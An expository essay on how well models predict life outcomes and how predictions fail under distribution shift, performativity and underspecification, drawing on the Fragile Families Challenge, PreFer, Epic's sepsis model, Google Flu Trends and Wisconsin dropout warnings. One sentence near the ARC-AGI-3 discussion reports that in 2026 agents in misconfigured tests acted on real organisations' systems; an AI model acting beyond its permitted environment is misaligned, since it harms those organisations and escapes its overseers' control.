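The Fragile Families Challenge scored predictions by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error from predicting the training average for everyone. A model that only matches this baseline scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The best scores among the 160 teams were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, including eviction. *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (Rigobon,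 Jahani and colleagues, 2019) describes entries that won on three outcomes and were at most 20 percent better than predicting the average.

The organisers had also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome, or a close proxy for it, measured at age 9. The best entries beat it only slightly, and many entries did worse. The teams used a variety of techniques, yet for every outcome the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. On eviction, the errors were small for families that kept their homes and large for evicted families, as happens when a model gives nearly everyone a low risk.

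R² tends to be low for rare outcomes, so a model with an R² of 0.05 can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports that only 6 percent of the training families had experienced an eviction, and warns against comparing R² across outcomes of different frequency. Suppose the rent model correctly gave 200 of the 2,000 households a risk of 20 percent and the other 1,800 a risk of 1.1 percent. Two thirds of the evictions would then occur in a tenth of the households. Those predictions would greatly help an office decide whom to assist, even though the model's R² would be only 0.11.

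### Why the predictions missed

Lundberg's team went back to 40 of the families and interviewed 73 people. They chose many children whose grades were far from what the winning model had predicted, and the main interviewer did not know the children's actual or predicted grades.

Some of the reported events happened after age 9, when the data stopped. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a four-point scale but reported 1.75 for a term when he attended school online from the basement and often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

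In other cases the survey omitted something relevant or recorded it too coarsely. Lola did better than predicted. When she was a small child, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, but no survey question covered this. Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant of four possible answers. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her average was 1.25, compared with a prediction of 2.71.

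People can easily find an explanation for an outcome once they know it, and many children lose a parent without leaving school. The interviews therefore cannot establish that any of these facts would have improved the predictions. The researchers found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have helped much.

They also explain why simply adding questions is risky. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a linear model would have to estimate 500,500 parameters from the contest's 2,121 training families.

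### More outcomes and more people

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) extended the Challenge in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the chosen model predicted no better than the average outcome would. The median gain in R² over a model with a single input variable was 0.01.

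A few outcomes were much more predictable, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes change slowly or follow a regular course, so earlier measurements largely predict them. For height, a model using only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 did as well as the best complex model. Cantrell and colleagues used half of the same families, so their results cover more outcomes but don't show whether the sample was too small.

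The Dutch contest PreFer addressed sample size directly. In it, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*). One dataset was a detailed survey and the other was the national registers, which cover tax, work, education, housing and family ties. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of actual births that a model predicted and the share of its predicted births that happened.

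| | Survey | National registers |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases with known outcomes | 987 | About 4 million |
| People who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Births the best model found | 66% | 64% |
| Predicted births that happened | 91% | 55% |
| Best F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 of a simple demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The survey model scored higher partly because births were more common in its sample. When the organisers matched the frequencies, its F1 fell to 0.63, still no worse than the register model's. When both models made predictions for the same people, the survey model had the lower squared error.

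Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model that used only those intentions scored 0.64, and only 38 percent of the entries that used the survey beat it. The registers did not record these intentions, and their larger sample made up for little of the gap. The register model improved only marginally beyond about 100,000 people, and cutting its sample to the survey's size lowered its score only to 0.50.

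Newer kinds of neural network did not improve predictions either. A fine-tuned language model and a network trained on sequences of life events each scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below an ensemble of decision trees. But the contest ran in 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since.

Sivak and colleagues then estimated how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated people with realistic ages, partners and intentions. Those who wanted a child tried every month, and random draws determined when they conceived and whether the pregnancy lasted. A few births came from failed contraception. A model given all the information about these people except the random draws had an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 on the simulated survey, depending on how many births came from failed contraception.

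Chance in conception and pregnancy therefore explains roughly a quarter to just over half of the survey model's shortfall from a perfect score. The true share could be larger, since the simulation left out lost jobs and broken relationships, or smaller, since better medical data might explain some of what the simulation treated as random.

### From poor predictions to unpredictable lives

Many people conclude from results like these that social outcomes are unpredictable. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

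1. The best available models predicted the outcomes poorly.
2. No other method would have done much better with the same data.
3. No other data would have helped much.
4. Whatever the best method and the best data leave unexplained is chance, so the outcomes are unpredictable.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, point out that a contest score alone supports only a claim about performance on similar data. Before concluding that outcomes are unpredictable, researchers have to rule out other explanations, such as small samples and missing variables. Sara McLanahan, one of the Challenge's organisers, similarly said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables, and that it was too early to know which (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

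There is good evidence that other methods would not have helped much. In both contests, teams using very different techniques made similar predictions, and in PreFer the five best register models all missed the same 21 percent of people who had a child. The Challenge teams might have agreed because they all learned from the same 2,121 families, but the Dutch registers largely rule out that explanation for births. Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, conclude that sample size is unlikely to be the main problem and that lives may be inherently unpredictable.

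The claim about other data is much weaker, and PreFer provides a counterexample. A survey of about a thousand people did at least as well as the registers, which had four million training cases, because the survey included a better question. A researcher with only the registers could reasonably have concluded that an F1 of 0.59 was close to the limit, since varied methods scored nearly the same and the learning curve had gone flat. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available.

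Other missing information may be just as useful. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) reports good predictions from essays written by people born in Britain in 1958, which most surveys and registers do not have. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026) used basic social and demographic information to predict how long individuals live, and reports a best R² of 0.013. Those variables explain little of the variation in lifespan, but a study with medical records might do better.

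The evidence suggests that most individual outcomes are hard to predict years ahead from the records institutions usually hold, and that collecting the same records on more people will not help much. The birth-intention result suggests an inexpensive experiment for the city office, which could ask tenants whether they expect to be able to pay the rent over the next few months. This might improve its predictions more than another thousand old files would, although tenants may answer differently once they know that help depends on their answers.

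Birhane's *Automating Ambiguity* (2021) goes further and argues that predicting complex human behaviour precisely is impossible in principle. Even if that is true, the office only needs to know which groups face a higher risk, not exactly what will happen to any one household. The example with an R² of 0.11 shows that a model can be useful for this even when it is wrong about most of the people it flags.

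### Sunstein's argument and the forecasting contests

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, uses the Challenge in a broader argument that AI cannot make central planning work. *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises his working paper. Some predictions, such as the result of a coin flip, would require near-perfect calculation from an impossibly large number of variables. Others concern complex systems whose parts influence one another. Here Sunstein draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, an opponent of planning, who thought such systems could make prediction actually impossible. Whether two people will fall in love may depend on their childhoods, that morning's weather and countless other things.

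The Challenge's models had to predict six years ahead, and their results were disappointing compared with those of a four-variable model, which itself did better than guessing the average. The summary has him citing them inaccurately, as only slightly better than chance at predicting the following year.

The argument does not depend on that error, but it does depend on missing data, since Sunstein accepts that an AI that knew everything might succeed. He also accepts that a powerful AI with enough data could give accurate probability ranges even within a complex system. The argument is therefore strong against planning that requires certainty about individuals or the course of an economy, but much weaker against ranking households by risk.

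AI systems seem to be getting better at forecasting public events. Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that an AI had won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest in which entrants estimate the probabilities of future events. If the events were pure chance, only luck would decide the winner, so repeated wins would show that AI systems can find information that other forecasters miss, but a win in a single season is weaker evidence. A ranking also only compares entrants with each other, so the winner may still have been far from certain about most of the questions.

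The questions in these contests are also easier than the Challenge's. Forecasters usually predict weeks or months ahead and can update their estimates as news comes in, while the Challenge's entrants had to predict six years ahead from data that ended at age 9. Lundberg and colleagues are pessimistic about predicting life outcomes but expect very short horizons to be an exception. The Allegheny County models have a similar advantage, since they predict 12 months ahead for tenants who already face eviction.

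Mökander and Schroeder (2021), in *AI and Social Theory*, reject the idea that social phenomena are inherently unpredictable. Their main example is the sociologist Randall Collins, who predicted in 1980 that the Soviet Union would break down, based on a theory about the costs of expanding empires. The forecast was impressive, but it means little unless we know how many similar theories failed. A theory that predicts the fall of a state also may not help predict what happens to any one of its citizens.

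### Ranges with a known success rate

The office cannot remove most of this uncertainty, but it can measure it with conformal prediction, which turns any model's outputs into ranges that contain the true value at a chosen rate.

Suppose a network predicts how many dollars each household will owe in six months, and the office wants ranges that contain the actual debt 90 percent of the time. The office takes 99 past households not used in training, called the calibration cases, and computes an error score for each. Here the score is the size of the difference between the predicted and actual debt. The office sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. If that is $640, the range for a new household runs from $640 below the prediction to $640 above it.

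The 90th smallest calibration score is the right choice because adding the new household's error would make 100 scores. If nothing sets the new household apart from the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. Any score in that group is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. For n calibration cases, the office finds the rank to use by multiplying n + 1 by 0.9 and rounding up.

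The method assumes that the 100 households are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. It assumes nothing about the quality of the network, so a poor network only makes the ranges wide. Exchangeability fails under distribution shift and under performativity, where a prediction changes the outcome it predicts.

The 90 percent is also an average over all households, so a model can reach it while missing rare outcomes. The model that always predicts "no eviction" would easily meet the target with its 97 percent accuracy. The office can avoid this by calibrating separately on evictions and non-evictions. The error score for an outcome is then 1 minus the probability that the network gave it.

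About 12 of the 400 held-out tenancies end in eviction. Since 0.9 × 13 is 11.7, the office has to use the 12th smallest of their scores, which is the largest. Suppose it belongs to a household the network rated at 2 percent. Eviction then stays on the list of possible outcomes for every new household rated at 2 percent or more. The office uses the 351st smallest score from the other 388 tenancies. If that corresponds to a rating of 8 percent, "no eviction" stays on the list for every new household rated at 8 percent or less.

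For households rated between 2 and 8 percent, the list contains both outcomes, so the network abstains and a caseworker decides. Above 8 percent, the list contains only eviction, but eviction is still unlikely. Of the 388 households that kept their homes, 37 were rated above 8 percent, at least three times as many as were evicted in that range.

The 2 percent cutoff depends on a single household. If the network had rated that household at 0.1 percent instead, it would abstain on nearly everyone rated below 8 percent, and the caseworker would have to read most of the files.

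## Settings that differ from the training data, change, or react

The office's ranges keep their 90 percent success rate only while new households resemble the calibration cases. When that resemblance ends, the kind of change determines how much the predictions worsen and how likely the office is to notice.

### What can shift

In the tenancies on file, P(x) is the distribution of households' input variables, P(y) is the share of tenancies that ended in eviction, and P(y | x) is the risk of eviction for households with given input variables.

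If a new university campus fills the city with tenants under 25, who are rare in the files, the mix of cases changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Any given household's risk stays the same, but the network has to estimate it for kinds of household that barely appear in its training data. The office can detect the change as soon as applications arrive, by comparing ages, incomes and rents with those on file. It can also train a second model to tell old applications from new ones. If that model does better than guessing on held-out applications, the mix has changed.

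Label shift is a change in the share of each outcome. Imagine a recession that doubles the eviction rate from 3 to 6 percent, while the households that lose their homes look just like those that lost them before. The network still ranks households correctly, but its estimates are too low. The office can correct them with Bayes' rule, by multiplying the odds of each estimate, p/(1 − p), by

(0.06/0.94) / (0.03/0.97) ≈ 2.06

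which turns a risk of 11 percent into 20 percent.

The office can estimate the new eviction rate before the evictions happen, using the share of households that the network flags. Suppose that in the old records the network flags 75 percent of the households that later lost their homes and 10 percent of the others. If the eviction rate is q, it will flag 0.10 + 0.65q of all households, which is 12 percent before the recession and 14 percent during it. This two-point rise is easy to miss, because chance alone typically moves the share by about one point among 1,000 applications. The calculation also assumes a pure label shift, but an influx of poorer tenants could add just as many flags.

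A new eviction law changes the relationship between a household's circumstances and its risk of eviction, which is called concept shift. If the law forbids eviction for less than three months' arrears, the risk for a household two months behind is suddenly much lower than the network's estimate. The applications look the same as before, so comparing input variables cannot reveal the change. Outcome data will reveal it only months later, so the office would learn of it sooner by following the news. There is also no simple correction, because the ranking of households may now be wrong as well as the estimates.

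Real events rarely fit only one type. A recession brings new kinds of applicant and also makes a household that is two months behind on payments less likely to catch up.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-records software, built a model to warn of it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the training data came from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

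Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random stay with sepsis above a random stay without it. Random scoring would give 0.5. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team measured 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67 percent.

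Some of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis rather than different patients, since a model that predicts sepsis well under one definition may do badly under another. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the testers used official American criteria, while Epic had defined sepsis by the treatment that doctors gave.

In a study described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so the Michigan result is a poor guide to how the model did elsewhere. The model may have used signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis as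 a shortcut. On data from before any test or treatment, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* explains, and hospitals could now fine-tune the model on their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. These figures come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who tested the revision on 227,091 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025. The old model ran silently in the background and had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at the four health systems. The new one did better at all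 of them:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC of the new model | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The cutoffs are the most useful row for a hospital considering buying the model. If Michigan had copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, even though both had tuned the model to their own patients. All four systems tuned the model, so the study cannot show how it performs without tuning. The scores also somewhat overstate the model's performance. The model gives no reliable estimate in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

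The first version was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and the second combines many decision trees, so neither is a neural network. A hospital that switched to a neural network would still have to check it on its own patients.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was also a simple model, and its problems came mostly from the link between input and outcome. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, describes how Google in 2008 compared 50 million common search queries with official figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. The model's estimates came out a week or two before the official figures.

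Google Flu Trends missed the first American wave of the H1N1 pandemic in 2009, and in the 2012–13 season its estimates peaked three weeks late and far too high, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness* puts the overestimate at more than 140 percent. A common explanation is that news coverage of flu led people who weren't ill to search for it.

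Google revised the Flu Trends model in 2009, 2013 and 2014, then ended the service in 2015. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, found that the last revision was not much better than the earlier ones. They also adjusted each week's estimate using the official figures and search estimates from the weeks just before, a correction Google could have made at the time. This cut the squared error by 44 percent in ordinary seasons and by 80 percent in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than the first official figures, which changed as doctors' late reports came in.

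The searches were therefore still informative, and the mistake was to rely on an old link between searches and flu without checking it against new outcomes. Flu outcomes arrive within weeks, but the city office waits months for its outcomes, so it could not correct a drifting model nearly as fast.

Driverless cars have even less room for correction. The office can pass a doubtful file to a caseworker, but an emergency brake has to act faster than a person can. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call a public road an open context, a setting that engineers cannot specify completely in advance. For example, a manhole cover can produce a false radar echo, and a car may have to share the road with another company's automated cars that drive by different norms. They argue from engineering principles and do not show how often such situations cause accidents.

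### Predictions that change the outcome

Google's published flu estimates have little or no effect on how flu spreads, but many other outcomes do react to predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because its model predicts a default, which makes the default more likely.

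Sepsis alerts may work this way too. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals began using the new model. This is only partly reassuring, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

The city office's predictions push the other way, since a high forecast brings help. Take a housing estate where 20 percent of households would lose their homes each year without any help. The office gives more help when the forecast is higher, and a forecast of θ percent lowers the eviction rate to

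20 − 0.5θ percent

The first model learned from years without help, so it forecasts a rate of 20 percent. In response, the office provides enough help to cut the rate to 10 percent. After retraining on the new records, the model forecasts 10 percent, so the office halves its help and the rate rises to 15 percent. The next forecasts are 15, 12.5 and 13.75 percent. They converge to 13.3 percent, where the forecast equals the rate it produces (θ = 20 − 0.5θ).

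Perdomo and colleagues call a model at such a point performatively stable. Write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using model θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a case z. A model θ\* is stable if, among all θ, it minimises

E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ\*)

In words, it is the best model for the outcomes that it has itself brought about, so retraining returns the same model. A performatively optimal model minimises

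E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here the outcomes change along with the model being judged, and the two definitions can pick different models.

They do on the estate. With the eviction rate r and the forecast θ written as fractions, the irreducible error and the learning error for one household add up to

r(1 − r) + (r − θ)²

At the stable forecast, the learning error is zero and the total is 0.116. The lowest possible total is 0.099, at a forecast of 22.5 percent, even though that forecast is nearly 14 points too high, since only 8.75 percent of households then lose their homes. The total is lower because the higher forecast leads to so much help that evictions become rare, and rare events have less irreducible error.

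The office may not want either forecast, because it cares about evictions and cost, which squared error doesn't measure. By the same formula, a forecast of 40 percent would end evictions on the estate, with a squared error of 0.16. The office should stop using the forecast to set the amount of help. It can instead estimate what would happen without help, and then decide separately how much to spend.

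### When retraining does not settle

The forecasts settled because the estate reacted only moderately. If the rate were 20 − kθ, each retraining would multiply the forecast's distance from the stable point by k. With k = 0.5, the distance halves each time. With k = 1, the forecasts keep alternating between 20 and 0. With a larger k, even a forecast that starts close to the stable point moves further away with each retraining. Because the rate cannot fall below zero, these forecasts also end up alternating between 20 and 0.

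Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Retraining converges if

ε < γ/β

where ε is how strongly the distribution of cases reacts to a change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change. For squared error on the estate, γ and β are both 2 and ε is k, so the condition is k < 1, as in the example. The theorem requires a loss with a single valley, which a neural network's loss usually does not have when plotted against its parameters. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that later work extended the convergence results to neural networks.

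The survey also describes a remedy, which is to make each retraining change the model less. On the estate with k = 1, the office could move its forecast only halfway towards the latest rate. The forecast would fall from 20 to 10, the next rate would also be 10, and the forecast would stay there.

Smaller steps do not always help. If the office pays everyone's arrears when the forecast is at least 15 percent and pays nothing otherwise, a forecast of 15 percent or more produces a rate of 0, and a lower forecast produces a rate of 20 percent. No forecast matches the rate it produces, so there is no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the retrained model alternates 1, 0, 1, 0. A cutoff applied to each household separately is less abrupt, because only the households near it cross it.

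Retraining can also settle on the worst possible forecast. Suppose landlords obtain the forecasts and refuse to negotiate with tenants in high-risk buildings, so that a forecast of θ percent raises the eviction rate to 10 + 0.8θ percent. Starting from a forecast of 10, retraining gives 18, 24.4, 29.5 and eventually 50. At 50 percent the forecast matches the eviction rate exactly, but half the households lose their homes and the squared error is higher than for any other forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen when ε lies between half of γ/β and γ/β. In this example, ε is 0.8 and γ/β is 1.

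Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a performative prediction did any good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts can shape outcomes and still match them so closely that no efficient test could tell the two apart, and discusses whether such forecasts are worth having. The landlords' 50 percent forecast is an example.

A useful warning, by contrast, can make an accurate forecast look wrong. In the estate's first year the model forecast a rate of 20 percent and the actual rate was 10, so an auditor with only those two numbers would conclude that the model had overstated the risk twofold. Similarly, if the office pays off a family's arrears and the family stays, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. A network retrained on those records learns that families three months behind are safe, although it was the help that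 kept them safe. At a minimum, the office has to record whom it helped. To find out whether the help worked, it also has to compare those households with similar ones that did not get it.

### Early warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 variables to estimate each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, then labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the results for about 215,000 students.

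The system ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent of those at high risk. But if the warnings worked, high-risk labels should have improved students' chances, making them what Perdomo and colleagues call "self-negating prophecies".

They tested this with a regression discontinuity. The state gave a student the high-risk label if an upper estimate of the chance of graduating fell below 78.5 percent. Students just below and just above that line were nearly identical except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the line measures the label's effect. Among 1,888 students close to the line, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6, so it may have kept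 many students in school or had no effect. The estimate also applies only to students near the line, who were not the ones at greatest risk.

Even a clearer estimate would not have shown how schools contributed to the effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state neither prescribed how schools should act on the scores nor systematically recorded what help students received. If the true effect was zero, nobody can tell whether schools ignored the warnings or gave help that didn't work.

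The scores were badly calibrated and consistently overstated the risk of dropping out. White students with an actual graduation rate of 80 percent had scores of around 35 percent. Successful warnings would also make the scores overstate the risk, but a label that raises the graduation rate by five points cannot account for a 45-point gap. Non-white students with the same actual rate had scores closer to 60 percent, so a school working down the list from the lowest score would have reached the white students first.

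The study found that the state may not have needed individual scores. Variables that described only the school and district, such as size, budget and the make-up of the student body, identified a group about as suitable for help as the individual scores did. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of all the state's dropouts. The finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying it to places like New York City. It also assumes that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. The city office could run the same check by testing whether ranking buildings finds as many evictions as ranking households. If it does, the office can send caseworkers to the highest-risk buildings without using most personal files.

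### Unfamiliar puzzles and real societies

The sepsis, flu and dropout models all had fixed input variables and could not seek more information about unclear cases. Current AI agents can, and there is now good evidence that they can handle some unfamiliar settings. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must discover the rules by acting. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, it reported a best AI score of 0.5 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. The two scores are comparable because this result used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

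Developers had six months to prepare their models for this kind of game, so familiarity with the format may explain part of the rise. Even so, the claim that neural networks always fail outside their training data is no longer tenable.

The games are easier for an agent than a city because their rules stay the same while the agent learns them, and each move shows its result at once. *SYMBIOSIS* (Sethi, Martin and Klu, 2025) describes society as a complex adaptive system, in which people respond to what happens and many effects arrive late or feed back on their causes. It cites predictive policing, where a department sends more police to a district because of a crime forecast, the police make more arrests, and the arrest records then support a higher forecast. An agent that tried out eviction policies as it tries out moves in a game would wait months for each result, and families would lose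 their homes because of its mistakes.

Unlike the rent model, an agent could still read a new eviction law on the day it passed and list for the office the households the law protects. This would address part of the one shift that comparing input variables cannot reveal, but the agent could not determine how landlords and judges would respond.

Developers can also be wrong about where a system is running, and skill in unfamiliar settings does not protect against that mistake. In 2026, agents in misconfigured tests acted on the systems of real organisations.

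## Rules that fit the data but fail elsewhere

A change of setting does the most harm when a network was trained on too few records to determine which of several rules was right. The network still learns one of them, and if it is opaque, its users may not find out which one until conditions change.

### Two rules with the same score

Suppose the city has several district offices, and the North office recorded 57 of the 60 evictions. North opened a file only when a tenant had fallen at least three months behind on rent, while the other offices kept a file on every tenancy. In this simplified version of the records, North has 200 files, and none of the other 1,800 files is for a household that far behind.

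In these files, the rules "flag everyone in the North district" and "flag everyone three months in arrears" pick out the same 200 households and catch the same 57 evictions, so they get the same score on any held-out sample from the files. The district rule works only because of how one office kept its files. It is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere.

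A very small model shows what training does with such records. Let D be 1 for a North household and 0 for any other, and let A be 1 for a household at least three months in arrears and 0 otherwise. The model estimates the risk p from

ln[p/(1 − p)] = b + uD + vA

Because D and A are equal in every file, the loss depends only on the sum of u and v. The best fit has b = −6.40 and u + v = 5.48, which gives a risk of 28.5 percent in North and 0.17 percent elsewhere. Every way of splitting 5.48 between the two weights fits equally well, but the splits disagree about households unlike any in the files:

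| Weight on district (u) | Weight on arrears (v) | Risk for a South household in arrears | Risk for a North household without arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.48 | 0 | 0.17% | 28.5% |
| 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 5.48 | 28.5% | 0.17% |

The split depends on the random starting values of u and v and on how the variables are coded, neither of which has anything to do with evictions. Gradient descent changes u and v by the same amount at every step, so any gap between their starting values is still there at the end. If a programmer had coded arrears as 0 and 0.1 instead of 0 and 1, and both weights had started at zero, the district code would have ended up with 99 percent of the effect.

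Anyone can see the problem in this model by looking at the values of u and v. In the rent model, the effect of the district code passes through two hidden layers, and none of the 481 parameters shows by itself how large that effect is.

Real files would rarely match this perfectly, but a few exceptions might not help. Suppose five households outside North were also three months behind, each with a true risk of 28.5 percent. The chance that all five kept their homes is 19 percent, and if they did, the district code would fit the records better. A random test set of 400 would contain only about one of the five.

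### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Testing on that data can show that a model is one of these, but can't distinguish between them.

One example is an epidemic in its early weeks, when infections grow at a rate of β − 1/τ, where β is the transmission rate and τ is the average time people stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so many pairs of β and τ fit them equally well. Two such pairs can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

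To look for the problem in neural networks, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and other random choices. The team also made 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, which had the same pretraining on a different image collection and differed only in the final stage of training. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. Some used distorted pictures, and one, ObjectNet, showed familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

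| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its score on distorted ones. Any two copies gave different answers for 16 percent of ordinary pictures and 51 percent of ObjectNet pictures.

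Still, most of the drop in accuracy was common to all the copies. The average ResNet-50 lost 56 points on pixelated pictures, so even the best seed would not have produced a robust model. The team varied little besides the seed, though, and other arbitrary training choices might have produced larger differences.

Their language experiment shows more directly that versions of the same model can rely on a shortcut to different degrees. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. They measured how closely each version's judgements about sentences such as "a doctor is walking" followed the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. A developer could therefore have used a version that relied much less on gender without giving up accuracy.

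That is not possible when the shortcut improves the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had made around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may have carried information that the rest of the picture lacked. If so, the most accurate model for those pictures had to use them, and retraining with another seed would not have removed the flaw.

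A model for predicting acute kidney injury, trained on hospital records, was more like BERT. Doctors order extra blood tests for patients they are worried about, so the timing of a test is informative even without its result. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed tests unrelated to the diagnosis, fifteen versions of the model with similar scores on the ordinary evaluation all tended to do worse, but by different amounts. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time stamp did just as well on the ordinary evaluation. The city office could likewise drop the district code, although rent levels might still reveal the district.

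### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to see what they learned. X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so, like the earlier groups, they combined two collections. The 408 positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Every systematic difference between the collections therefore matched the diagnosis, just as the district code matches arrears in the simplified files.

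DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, then trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other. The AUC was about 0.99 on held-out images from the training dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

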